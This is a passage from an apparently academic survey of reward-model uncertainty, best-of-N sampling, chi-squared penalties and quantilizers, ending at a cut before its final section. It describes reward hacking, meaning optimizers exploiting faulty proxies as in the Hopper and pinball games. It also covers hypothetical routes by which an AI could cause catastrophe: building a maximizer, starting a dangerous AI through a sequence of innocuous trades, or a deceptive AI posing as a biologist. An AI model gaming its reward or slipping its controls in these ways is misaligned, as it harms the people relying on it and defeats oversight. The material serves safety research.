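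Some of the spread among reward models may not reflect uncertainty, because comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine only the differences between scores. If one model scores two answers 3 and 1 and another scores them 8 and 6, the models agree completely about the pair, but their scores for each answer differ by 5. Eisenstein and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity by adding a small training penalty that keeps the scores for each pair centered on zero. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, avoid it by training a model that takes both answers and predicts the difference between their scores.

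Ensembles are also small, usually three to ten models. With normal scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from K models is √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71% for five models. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 models. With five, the estimated variance will be less than half the true variance for one answer in four, and less than a tenth of it for nearly one in fifty. The penalty is itself an estimate, so the optimizer's curse applies to it too, and a search through thousands of answers will tend to find overrated ones on which the models happen to agree.

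Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, since a handful of scores gives even less information about the distribution's finer shape. The exact formula is also biased. On average, it isn't pessimistic enough, because a small ensemble may contain no model that would have given the rare low score.

### Errors that every model shares

Even a very large ensemble cannot detect a mistake that all its members make. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness against an ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble favored these changes, so there was no disagreement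 to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves answers far from the data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the algebra. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part c that all J models share and a part u of its own, all independent. Then

variance of the error in the mean score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

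expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) × Var(u)

The second line does not include the shared term, Var(c). If Var(c) is 1, Var(u) is 0.25 and there are five models, the mean score has an error variance of 1.05, but the expected disagreement is only 0.2. Adding more models cannot lower the error variance below 1.

No statistic computed from the scores can recover the error that all the models share. If an answer were better by some amount and every model underrated it by that much more, the scores would be the same. Measuring this shared error requires an outside signal of quality, such as human ratings or an exact checker. Noise in that signal looks just like shared error, so Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside signals of different kinds.

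Studies of language models used as judges suggest that shared errors are large. J judges with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 and found almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth.

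Part of the overlap comes from the base language models that reward models are trained from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced systematic differences in reward models' preferences to their base models, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favor text written by their own base model. The members of an ensemble built on a single base model would share these biases.

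Mixing base models helps only to a degree. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, but judges built on different models still had an average correlation of 0.24. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average verdict of evaluators from four model families. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose and then fell, while the reward kept climbing. The experiment used a plain average, so it does not show whether a disagreement penalty would have delayed the fall.

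### Uncertainty from a single model

Running five reward models on every answer takes a lot of computation, so several groups have tried to get an uncertainty estimate from a single model. One method that adds little computation keeps the language model fixed and puts a Bayesian linear model on top of its internal features. The uncertainty is then small for answers whose features resemble those in the training comparisons, much like Jin and colleagues' penalty for linear tasks in offline reinforcement learning.

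*RewardUQ* (2026) compared this Bayesian method with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to produce varying scores. The Bayesian method did best in most settings, but an ensemble beat it on one of the three training datasets. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The study measured accuracy and calibration on fixed comparisons and did not train any language models against the results.

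Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained one model to predict a range for each score instead of a single number. They tested each method on the half of the answers it was most certain about. On one dataset, the model's predictions explained 54% of the variation in ratings, compared with 40% for an ensemble. These figures depend on how accurate the predictions are as well as how good the uncertainty estimates are.

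For training, Pan and colleagues multiply the difference between an answer's score and its group's average by signal variance/(signal variance + noise variance), the weight w from the shrinkage formula. This moves the score of an uncertain, low-scoring answer up toward the average, whereas a disagreement penalty would lower it further. Pan and colleagues leave broad tests of this in reinforcement learning to future work, and they warn that the ranges may be unreliable once training moves the answers away from the data used to calibrate them.

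Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested their method in training. They calculated how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move an answer's score from one side of its group's average to the other, and gave less weight to answers that a tiny change would move. In tests against a gold reward, the method had the highest win rate in most settings. The comparison included a variance-penalized ensemble.

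Xu and colleagues send the pairs of answers with the highest reward-model uncertainty to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger and slower model. They measure uncertainty by how far a pair is from the reward model's training data, the kind of measure that Eisenstein and colleagues had recommended. On a benchmark of difficult comparisons, accuracy rose from 68% to 82% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 44% of pairs, and to 77% when it judged the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

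The gains in training were smaller. Sending about 18% of pairs to the larger model raised the trained model's win rate on a set of hard prompts from 28.1% to 29.8%. Sending a similar number of random pairs raised it to 28.5%. The larger model adds evidence from outside the reward model, which disagreement within an ensemble cannot do, but the pairs on which the reward model is confidently wrong are never sent to it.

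## Best-of-N sampling and the chi-squared penalty

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the reference model and returns the one the reward model scores highest, without any further training. The couple chose a restaurant in the same way, so the optimizer's curse applies directly. A larger N raises the chance of finding a good answer, but also of finding an overrated one.

### How far best-of-N moves from the reference

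Suppose we rank every answer the reference model could write by its score, and let u be the fraction that score lower than a given answer. For best-of-N to return that answer, one of the N samples has to be it and the other N − 1 have to score lower. If there are no ties, its density ratio is therefore

N × u^(N − 1)

With N = 100, the top answer becomes 100 times as likely, and an answer at the median has almost no chance of being selected. No answer becomes more than N times as likely, so best-of-N is roughly like sampling from the top 1/N of the reference distribution, as a quantilizer does.

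The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the winning answers. That gives log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. For the highest of N samples, log u averages −1/N, so

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Ties make the true KL divergence smaller than log N − (N − 1)/N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that it is at most the average of log((1 − (1 − p)^N)/p), where p is the reference model's probability of giving the chosen answer. If the reference model gives the winning answer half the time, best-of-100 has a KL divergence of at most about 0.69, whereas the first formula gives 3.62.

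The average density ratio grows much faster with N than the KL divergence does. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), the ratio is at most N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2.

To see how extra samples can do harm, suppose true values lie between 0 and 1. Five percent of the reference model's answers are worth 0.9, and the reward model correctly scores them 0.9. One answer in 1,000 is worthless but scores 1 because the reward model misses its flaw. All the others are worthless and score 0.

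| N | KL, at most | Average density ratio, at most | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The true value peaks at 0.82 with about 77 samples, which almost certainly include a good answer and rarely include an overrated one. With more samples, the true value falls while the score keeps rising, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

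### What coverage allows

Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a reward model by ε², the mean squared error of its scores on answers from the reference model. In the example ε² is 0.001, because one answer in 1,000 is off by 1. A low ε² doesn't guarantee accurate scores for a policy that favors rare answers. To relate the two, Huang and colleagues use the coverage coefficient C, the policy's average density ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

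average error under the policy ≤ √(C × ε²)

A policy that always gives one of the good answers has a C of 20, since it concentrates on 5% of the reference distribution. The bound is √(20 × 0.001), or about 0.14. A reward model could reach this bound if its scores were off by 0.14 on every good answer and exact on all the others.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method can rule out losses of this size. Take any method that works from sampled answers, their probabilities and their scores, and any coverage level C from 16 up to the highest that a policy can have. There is a problem on which the method falls short of some policy with coverage no worse than C by at least

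¼ × √(C × ε²)

For the numbers above, this is 0.035. Drawing more answers does not help, because the scores are still the method's only information about the true rewards. The bound describes the worst case, so a method may do better on a particular problem.

Best-of-N can do worse than this limit requires. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues bound its loss by

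C/N + √(N × ε²)

The first term reflects the risk that the sample contains nothing as good as the policy's answers. The second is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound again, with N in place of C because the average density ratio of best-of-N grows with N. Setting N to around (C/ε)^(2/3) best balances the two terms and gives a loss of around (C × ε²)^(1/3).

This cube root shrinks more slowly than the square root in the lower limit. If a better reward model cut ε² by a factor of a million, the lower limit would fall by a factor of 1,000, but the bound for best-of-N would fall by a factor of only 100. A better proof could not remove this gap, because for every N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with good coverage on which best-of-N loses about as much as the bound allows.

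Best-of-N comes close to the limit when the good policy's highest density ratio is about the same as its average, as in the example, where the ratio is 20 for every good answer. This condition fails for a policy that raises one answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and barely changes the rest, because its average density ratio is about 2 but its highest is 1,000.

### A linear rule with a threshold

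In best-of-N, the same number determines how many answers the search covers and how far the choice moves from the reference. InferenceTimePessimism, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, separates the two. N sets the amount of computation, and a second number β sets the amount of caution. The algorithm aims for the policy that maximizes

average of r(x) under π − (β/2) × χ²(π, π₀)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average density ratio minus 1. Raising π(x) slightly adds reward at the rate r(x) and adds penalty at the rate β × π(x)/π₀(x). At the optimum, the difference between these rates must be the same number λ for every answer the policy uses. Otherwise, moving some probability from one answer to another would improve the result. Solving r(x) − β × π(x)/π₀(x) = λ gives

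π(x) = π₀(x) × max(0, (r(x) − λ)/β)

The policy never gives answers that score below the threshold λ, whose value makes the probabilities sum to 1. Above the threshold, the density ratio rises linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. With scores between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most 1 + 1/β. For β = 0.05 that is 21, while the KL penalty allows ratios up to e²⁰, or about 485 million.

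The algorithm approximates this policy in three steps:

1. Draw N answers from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max(0, (r − λ)/β) averages 1 over these answers.
3. Go through a set of N answers, accept each with a probability proportional to that quantity, and return the first one accepted. If none passes, return one more random answer.

The number of samples it needs grows roughly as 1/β, whereas doing the same for the KL rule would take a number that grows like e^(1/β).

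The chi-squared penalty works as a form of pessimism because √(C × ε²) is never more than (β/2) × C + ε²/(2β). Apart from an amount that is the same for every policy, the penalty therefore covers the whole average error that a policy could suffer. The penalized score is a lower bound on true value up to that constant, and the argument for lower bounds in offline reinforcement learning carries over. The ideal policy loses at most

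β × C + ε²/β

where C is the coverage of the good policy. Setting β to ε/√C makes this 2√(C × ε²), eight times the limit that applies to every method. The bound holds however large N becomes, because extra samples only bring the algorithm closer to the ideal policy.

In the example, ε/√C is about 0.007. With β set to that value, the chi-squared rule picks a good answer 97% of the time and an overrated one 3% of the time, for an average true value of 0.87. The KL rule reaches 0.85 with its best β. The chi-squared rule stays at 0.87 or 0.88 for any β between 0.007 and 0.046, but with β at 0.0001 it always picks an overrated answer. A developer therefore has to choose β, and the formula for it uses C and ε, which are usually unknown.

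### Weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition problems) and college-level questions from MMLU. They ran best-of-N with 8,192 samples, and their own algorithm with the best β they found. The table lists changes in accuracy relative to the reference model, Mistral-7B, with the reward models ordered from smallest to largest.

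| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4% | −12% | +10% | −20% |
| Gemma-RM | +25% | +22% | +46% | +47% |
| Llama-RM | +57% | +58% | +130% | +133% |
| ARMO-RM | +53% | +64% | +91% | +102% |

With OASST, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers was worse than taking one at random, and pessimism prevented this. With ARMO-RM, pessimism reduced the gain from choosing among many answers. Huang and colleagues found that, on one GSM8K problem, ARMO-RM scored every wrong answer below the best correct ones. Drawing more answers to that problem could only help, so pessimism had a downside and no benefit.

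The comparison favors pessimism because Huang and colleagues tuned β but not N. They report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N does about as well as their algorithm. They attribute this to answers on these tests being either right or wrong, which makes the ideal policy's highest and average density ratios equal, as in the example. They expect their algorithm to have a larger advantage on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs, but have not tested this. On these benchmarks, the algorithm's practical benefit was protection against choosing N too large.

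### The same penalty in training

A chi-squared penalty can also replace or supplement the KL penalty during training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. At the KL-penalized optimum, each answer's reward equals β × log(π/π₀) plus a constant. DPO uses this formula to compute the rewards implied by the model, and adjusts the model until they predict the raters' choices.

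Chi-squared preference optimization changes one line of this method, replacing log(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀). This corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. It keeps the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can push probabilities to zero, where the formula no longer determines the reward.

Suppose β is 1 and the comparisons imply that one answer's reward is 4.6 higher than that of another answer, whose probability has not changed. DPO makes the first answer 100 times as likely as before, while the new method makes it about 4.2 times as likely.

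The paper uses a small example to argue that KL is too weak. Half of the reference model's output is a safe answer worth 0.5. Two rare answers each appear with probability 1 in 2,000. One is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, as is all the remaining output. In 1,000 comparisons, there is about a one in seven chance that neither rare answer appears. The data then provide no information about which one is good, and the fitted reward may favor the wrong one.

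If it does, the KL rule with β = 0.05 gives the worthless answer a probability of 96%, while the chi-squared rule gives it 0.6%. Raising β to about 0.15 recovers most of the KL policy's value, but the policy still loses 0.03 compared with always giving the safe answer. The best chi-squared policy loses 0.001. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* also constructs a harder problem on which no β gives KL a good result.

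With a suitable β, the new method's loss shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is the coverage of the policy it has to match. DPO, by contrast, needs the reference model to cover every policy that training might reach. The new method's stronger guarantee assumes that the raters' choices reflect an underlying reward. The paper proves that no method can offer this guarantee for arbitrary preferences, including circular ones.

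In a test on summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o judged how often each method's summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The chi-squared method adds a second penalty, so it is more cautious than DPO at the same β, which explains some of the gap in each row. At the best setting for both methods, the difference is smaller than the standard error. There is stronger evidence that the chi-squared method is more robust to the choice of β, since a tenfold cut ruined DPO's results but not those of the chi-squared method.

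### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The chi-squared rule treats two answers alike if they are equally common and have the same score, even if the reward model is reliable on only one of them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this makes the rule too conservative. They keep best-of-N but subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score.

To compute the penalty, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on answers the language model writes for GSM8K's training problems. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike these, and its squared error is the penalty. Curiosity-driven exploration in reinforcement learning uses the same kind of error as a bonus.

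Yu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B and the OASST reward model. They varied the penalty's weight from 0 (only the reward model's scores) to 1 (only the penalty).

| Weight on the penalty | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

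The best weight is high. Unlike the chi-squared rule, the method beats best-of-N even when best-of-N uses its best N. But choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model works almost as well, so the penalty does more than correct the scores. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Some of the improvement may therefore come from selecting answers in the usual format.

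The features matter too, since accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9% when the small network predicted the output of a random network instead. A larger network predicted the reward model's features more accurately but did slightly worse. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger network predicting the features of unfamiliar answers too well.

On harder problems, selecting by the penalty alone, without the reward model's scores, gave the highest accuracy. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, accuracy at N = 512 was 1.7% with scores alone, 11.0% with scores and penalty, and 22.1% with the penalty alone. The corresponding figures on MATH-500 were 8.5%, 10.1% and 11.9%. These results support strong caution when the reward model is poor. They are weak evidence about better reward models, because the one used here, OASST, is also the one with which best-of-N failed in Huang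 and colleagues' tests.

### Adjusting caution to each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, let the amount of caution vary from prompt to prompt. Their method weights each sampled answer by

(1 + (α − 1) × r/t)^(1/(α − 1))

where t controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weighting of a KL penalty, which they call optimistic. At α = 2 it is linear in the score, like the chi-squared rule, which they call pessimistic.

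The method chooses α based on how many answers score close to the maximum of 1. It estimates a number κ such that the share of answers within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). About 32% of answers score above 0.9 when κ = 2, but only one in 100,000 does when κ = 0.2. The method then sets α to 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is usually the median κ across prompts, so a typical prompt gets an α of 1.5.

Hsu and colleagues describe a large κ as a heavy tail, meaning that many answers have scores near the maximum, not that extreme errors are common. They argue that when high scores are rare, linear weighting would almost never select high-scoring answers, and exponential weighting does little harm. When many answers score near the maximum, exponential weighting moves so far from the reference that errors in the scores can outweigh the gain.

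In their tests with up to 1,024 samples, best-of-N's results eventually got worse, and the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher true rewards than the pessimistic rule without declining later as best-of-N did. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and can be misleading when the scores form several clusters.

Their analysis may exaggerate how weakly a chi-squared penalty has to favor high-scoring answers. They weight answers by 1 + r/t and leave out the adjustable threshold in Huang and colleagues' rule. Without the threshold, an answer that scores 1 is less than twice as likely to be chosen as an equally common one that scores 0.5, however small t is. With a threshold at 0.5, the second answer would never be chosen.

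The estimate of κ also comes from the scores alone, so it can't show whether the top answers' scores are accurate. If OASST and ARMO-RM spread their scores over a prompt's answers in the same way, the method would apply the same caution to both, although Huang and colleagues found that caution helped with OASST and hurt with ARMO-RM. Distinguishing the two cases requires some answers whose true quality is known.

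## Quantilizers

A developer who can't tell which scores are wrong can still limit the harm from them by capping how much more likely any option becomes than under the reference distribution. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a rule for AI systems in 2015, called a quantilizer. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by estimated value and samples from the top fraction q of the reference distribution, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. It imitates the reference distribution when q = 1 and approaches a maximizer over the actions that distribution ever takes as q approaches 0.

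### Ten promotions

Suppose a shop wants software to choose its weekly promotion. The reference distribution is how often its managers have used each of ten promotions, and each promotion has an estimated profit.

| Promotion | Estimated profit ($1,000) | Managers | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly text messages | 50 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Half-price sale | 30 | 4% | 20% | 5 |
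| Free delivery | 24 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Bundles | 20 | 15% | 25% | 1.7 |
| Loyalty points | 18 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Window display | 15 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Newspaper ad | 12 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Leaflets | 10 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Prize draw | 6 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| No promotion | 0 | 5% | 0 | 0 |

The top three promotions make up 15% of the managers' choices. To reach 20%, the quantilizer adds a third of the probability for bundles, then multiplies these probabilities by 5 to make the total 100%. If several actions tie at the cutoff, a formula in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their reference probabilities.

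Now suppose that hourly messages drive customers away and cost the shop $100,000 in later sales, a loss the estimate leaves out. The managers rarely send hourly messages, so with their usual choices this loss averages only $1,000 a week.

| q | Average estimate | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the managers) | 15.2 | 1 | 14.2 |
| 0.2 | 25.5 | 5 | 20.5 |
| 0.05 | 34.0 | 20 | 14.0 |
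| 0.01 (maximize) | 50.0 | 100 | −50.0 |

A moderate q beats both extremes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, called Goldilocks' law. Under this law, an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can do better than the status quo with a proxy that would lead a fully capable agent to catastrophe.

### The guarantee

Write P(a) for the probability of action a under the reference, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) for its hidden cost, which must not be negative. Since Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q,

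average cost under Q = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × average cost under P

The proof does not depend on what the cost is or which actions incur it. In the shop, the quantilizer's cost equals the bound because the only action with a cost has the maximum density ratio.

This guarantee holds for every possible cost only if density ratios are capped at 1/q. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, a cost on that action alone would break the bound. Taylor also proved that no rule with the same cap has a higher average estimate than the quantilizer. The quantilizer gives the action with the highest estimate as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next highest, until no probability is left. Any other rule leaves some probability on a lower-ranked action that could move to a higher-ranked one without exceeding the cap.

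The guarantee's usefulness depends on how often the reference causes a catastrophe. Let the cost be 1 if an action causes a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so that the average cost is the chance of a catastrophe. If the reference causes a catastrophe once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000. If the reference causes a catastrophe once in a hundred actions, the bound is 100%, which every rule satisfies.

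### When the estimate can also be too low

In the shop, promotions can be worth less than their estimates but never more. Carey (2019) drops this restriction in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* He defines an action's hidden value as its true value minus its estimate, and assumes that the hidden value averages at least −k under the reference. For the shop, k is $1,000.

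If no action has a hidden value above some limit c, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee, with a suitable q:

average true value ≥ average estimate − (k + (1 − q) × c)/q

At q = 0.2, the shop's guarantee is $20,500 if c = 0. If c = $2,000, it falls to $12,500, less than the $14,200 guaranteed by copying the managers. If every ordinary promotion earned $2,000 more than its estimate, the hourly messages could have a hidden cost of $298,000 and the managers' average hidden value would still be no lower than −$1,000. With c = $2,000, the shop should raise q to 0.6, which guarantees $16,800.

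If losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either pure maximization or pure imitation. If a promotion can be worth at most $20,000 less than its estimate, sending the hourly messages guarantees $30,000. If the limit is $100,000, copying the managers is better. A quantilizer in between has a worse guarantee than one of these two, because every action it favors could have the largest possible loss while an action it avoids has an enormous hidden benefit.

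If neither losses nor benefits have a limit, only exact imitation of the reference distribution has any guarantee. Every other rule makes some action more common and another less common. The action made more common could have a huge hidden cost, and the one made less common could have a huge hidden benefit. These could cancel under the reference distribution but not under the new rule. Taylor recognized this problem, and MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, notes that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

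### Three games with faulty scores

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that an optimizer could exploit:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. The optimizer stayed on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The optimizer leaned forward and fell over.
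- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The optimizer trapped the ball.

The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the top fraction q of a set of human demonstrations, ranked by the proxy. They earned more true reward than the optimizers in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too positive.

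The results also did not match the theory. Quantilization worked best in Hopper, where leaning forward went along with better performance in the human demonstrations. In theory, it should have worked best in Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks in which the hidden value has an upper limit. Carey points out that the networks only approximate the quantilizer and learn from a sample of the reference. The top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is about four games, which is very little to imitate.

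### Best-of-N as an approximate quantilizer

A derivation in *BOND* (2024) shows that the density ratio of best-of-N sampling to the reference distribution is at most N, even when scores tie. The quantilizer's guarantee therefore applies with q = 1/N, so the average of any non-negative hidden cost is at most N times its average under the reference distribution.

The optimality result does not apply to best-of-N, because best-of-N has a gradual cutoff. For large N, only about 63% of the answers it returns come from the top 1/N of the reference distribution. In the shop example, the best of five random promotions has an average estimate of $24,000 and an average hidden cost of $4,900. The quantilizer with q = 0.2, which has the same cap of 5, averages $25,500 and $5,000.

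Best-of-N also lets a developer measure what a quantilizer would achieve. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) ranks a model's answers to each prompt by score and compares the average true value of the top fraction q with the average for all answers. The difference is what a quantilizer with that q would gain over the reference. One test used 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. When a reward model scored each answer together with its question, the top 1% were 5.4 percentage points more accurate than the average answer. When it scored the answers alone, the top 1% were 3.1 points less accurate than average, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have done worse than a random choice.

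Across five public sets of tasks, with 32 answers per prompt, Gui and colleagues found only a few such failures, all in code generation. But they also proved that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of answers has little effect until N approaches 1/δ. Tests with 32 answers therefore provide almost no evidence about a quantilizer with q = 0.001.

### Finding a distribution to trust

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples containing one rotten one. The pick is probably safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. This works only if most of the apples are good, and the paper raises the question of where such a trusted distribution would come from.

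Random actions are harmless in many settings but almost never useful, so a quantilizer would need a tiny q to find a good one. If the reference were random computer code, a given program of n bits would have a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, and a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ could run the highest-scoring program of that length. A small q is safe only if dangerous actions are much rarer in the reference than useful ones.

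Taylor suggested using human actions, which a generative model could learn to imitate. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers a language model trained on human text. A developer asks the model how a good person would accomplish a task, samples many answers and keeps the best. The model may imitate someone who only claims to be good. With enough samples, it may also produce something no human would write, such as the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

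Conditioning a model can also produce an exact quantilizer. By Bayes' rule, requiring an answer to score in the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each qualifying answer by 1/q and reduces the probability of the rest to zero. A reply to Jermyn notes that this is easy if the training data include rewards, since the developer can ask for an outcome in the top 5%. Conditions stated in words have a similar effect, but the size of the effect is unknown. If one author in 10,000 fits the description "extremely capable", asking for such an author can make a text up to 10,000 times as likely.

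Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to a generative model, because it makes the model more dangerous to the extent that it makes it more powerful. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 also needs about 1,000 samples per decision, and Jermyn suspects that a larger model or longer training would be a better use of the computation. Another respondent accepts the tradeoff between power and danger but argues that quantilizers should be compared with maximizers, which have no safe distribution to start from. The respondent adds that training a second model on the filtered outputs could avoid most of the extra sampling, and thinks the greater danger is that the training data are not safe to begin with.

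A quantilizer might also hand its task to a maximizer, since this would score well. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if delegation is bizarre under the reference distribution. By the guarantee, if people would build a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000. But *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own decision rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. It is discouraged from building a maximizer only because doing so is rare in the reference distribution.

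### Ordinary steps, extraordinary sequences

The cap of 1/q applies to a single decision. If a quantilizer makes T separate decisions, the caps multiply, and a particular sequence can become (1/q)^T times as likely. With q = 0.5, this factor is about a million after twenty decisions.

Taylor illustrates this with two games. In each, an agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The reference distribution is uniform. An agent that uses q = 1/8 in each game separately names two numbers above 0.875. Under the reference distribution, this happens once in 64 times, so a cost that arises only when both numbers are high can become 64 times as large. If the agent instead applies q = 1/8 to the two games together, it picks pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no cost can rise more than eightfold.

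In another example, a trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the reference does each half the time. Another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros. After a million decisions, it runs the recorded sequence as a program. The trading program could start a dangerous AI by making the right sequence of trades, even though each trade is only twice as likely as under the reference.

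Applying the cap to whole plans solves this in principle, but it leaves little freedom at each step. To keep a plan of 100 independent decisions within an overall factor of 100, an agent that treats all decisions alike could exclude only the lowest-ranked 4.5% of actions each time. Alternatively, one can assume that the hidden cost is a sum of separate costs, one for each decision. A quantilizer that treats every decision separately then has a total cost of at most 1/q times the reference's, but this assumption rules out cases like the trading program.

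In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy extended the additive version to tasks in which each action changes the situation for the next. The agent's reward leaves out an unknown, non-negative penalty that depends on the current state and action. All the agent knows is that the total penalty averages at most k under the reference policy. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state and action whose visits the new policy increases by the largest factor, so the agent maximizes

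average reward − k × (largest ratio of new visits to reference visits)

Kosoy proved that the best policy can depend only on the current state, and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding it. Quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. Kosoy's version could handle the trading program only if the state included the whole record of trades, but then the number of possible states would double every minute.

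Carey mentions that *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) had earlier analyzed quantilizing over many steps. Few people have tried to build quantilizers, and the *Quantilization* topic page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this work appeared, calls them more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Kolb (2025) proposes an implementation for deep reinforcement learning. The program would give a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions) no extra credit for reward above a threshold, and would otherwise stay close to a reference policy. The proposal reports no experiments.

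Kolb also identifies a problem with chance events. Suppose a reference policy sometimes buys lottery tickets. Nearly all of its trajectories that end with a million dollars include buying a ticket, so an agent that imitates those trajectories will buy tickets, but it cannot reproduce the luck. Taylor's definition avoids this problem because it ranks actions by expected value, but Kolb considers this ranking infeasible when a program has to choose one action at a time.

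### Setting q from the reliability of the estimates

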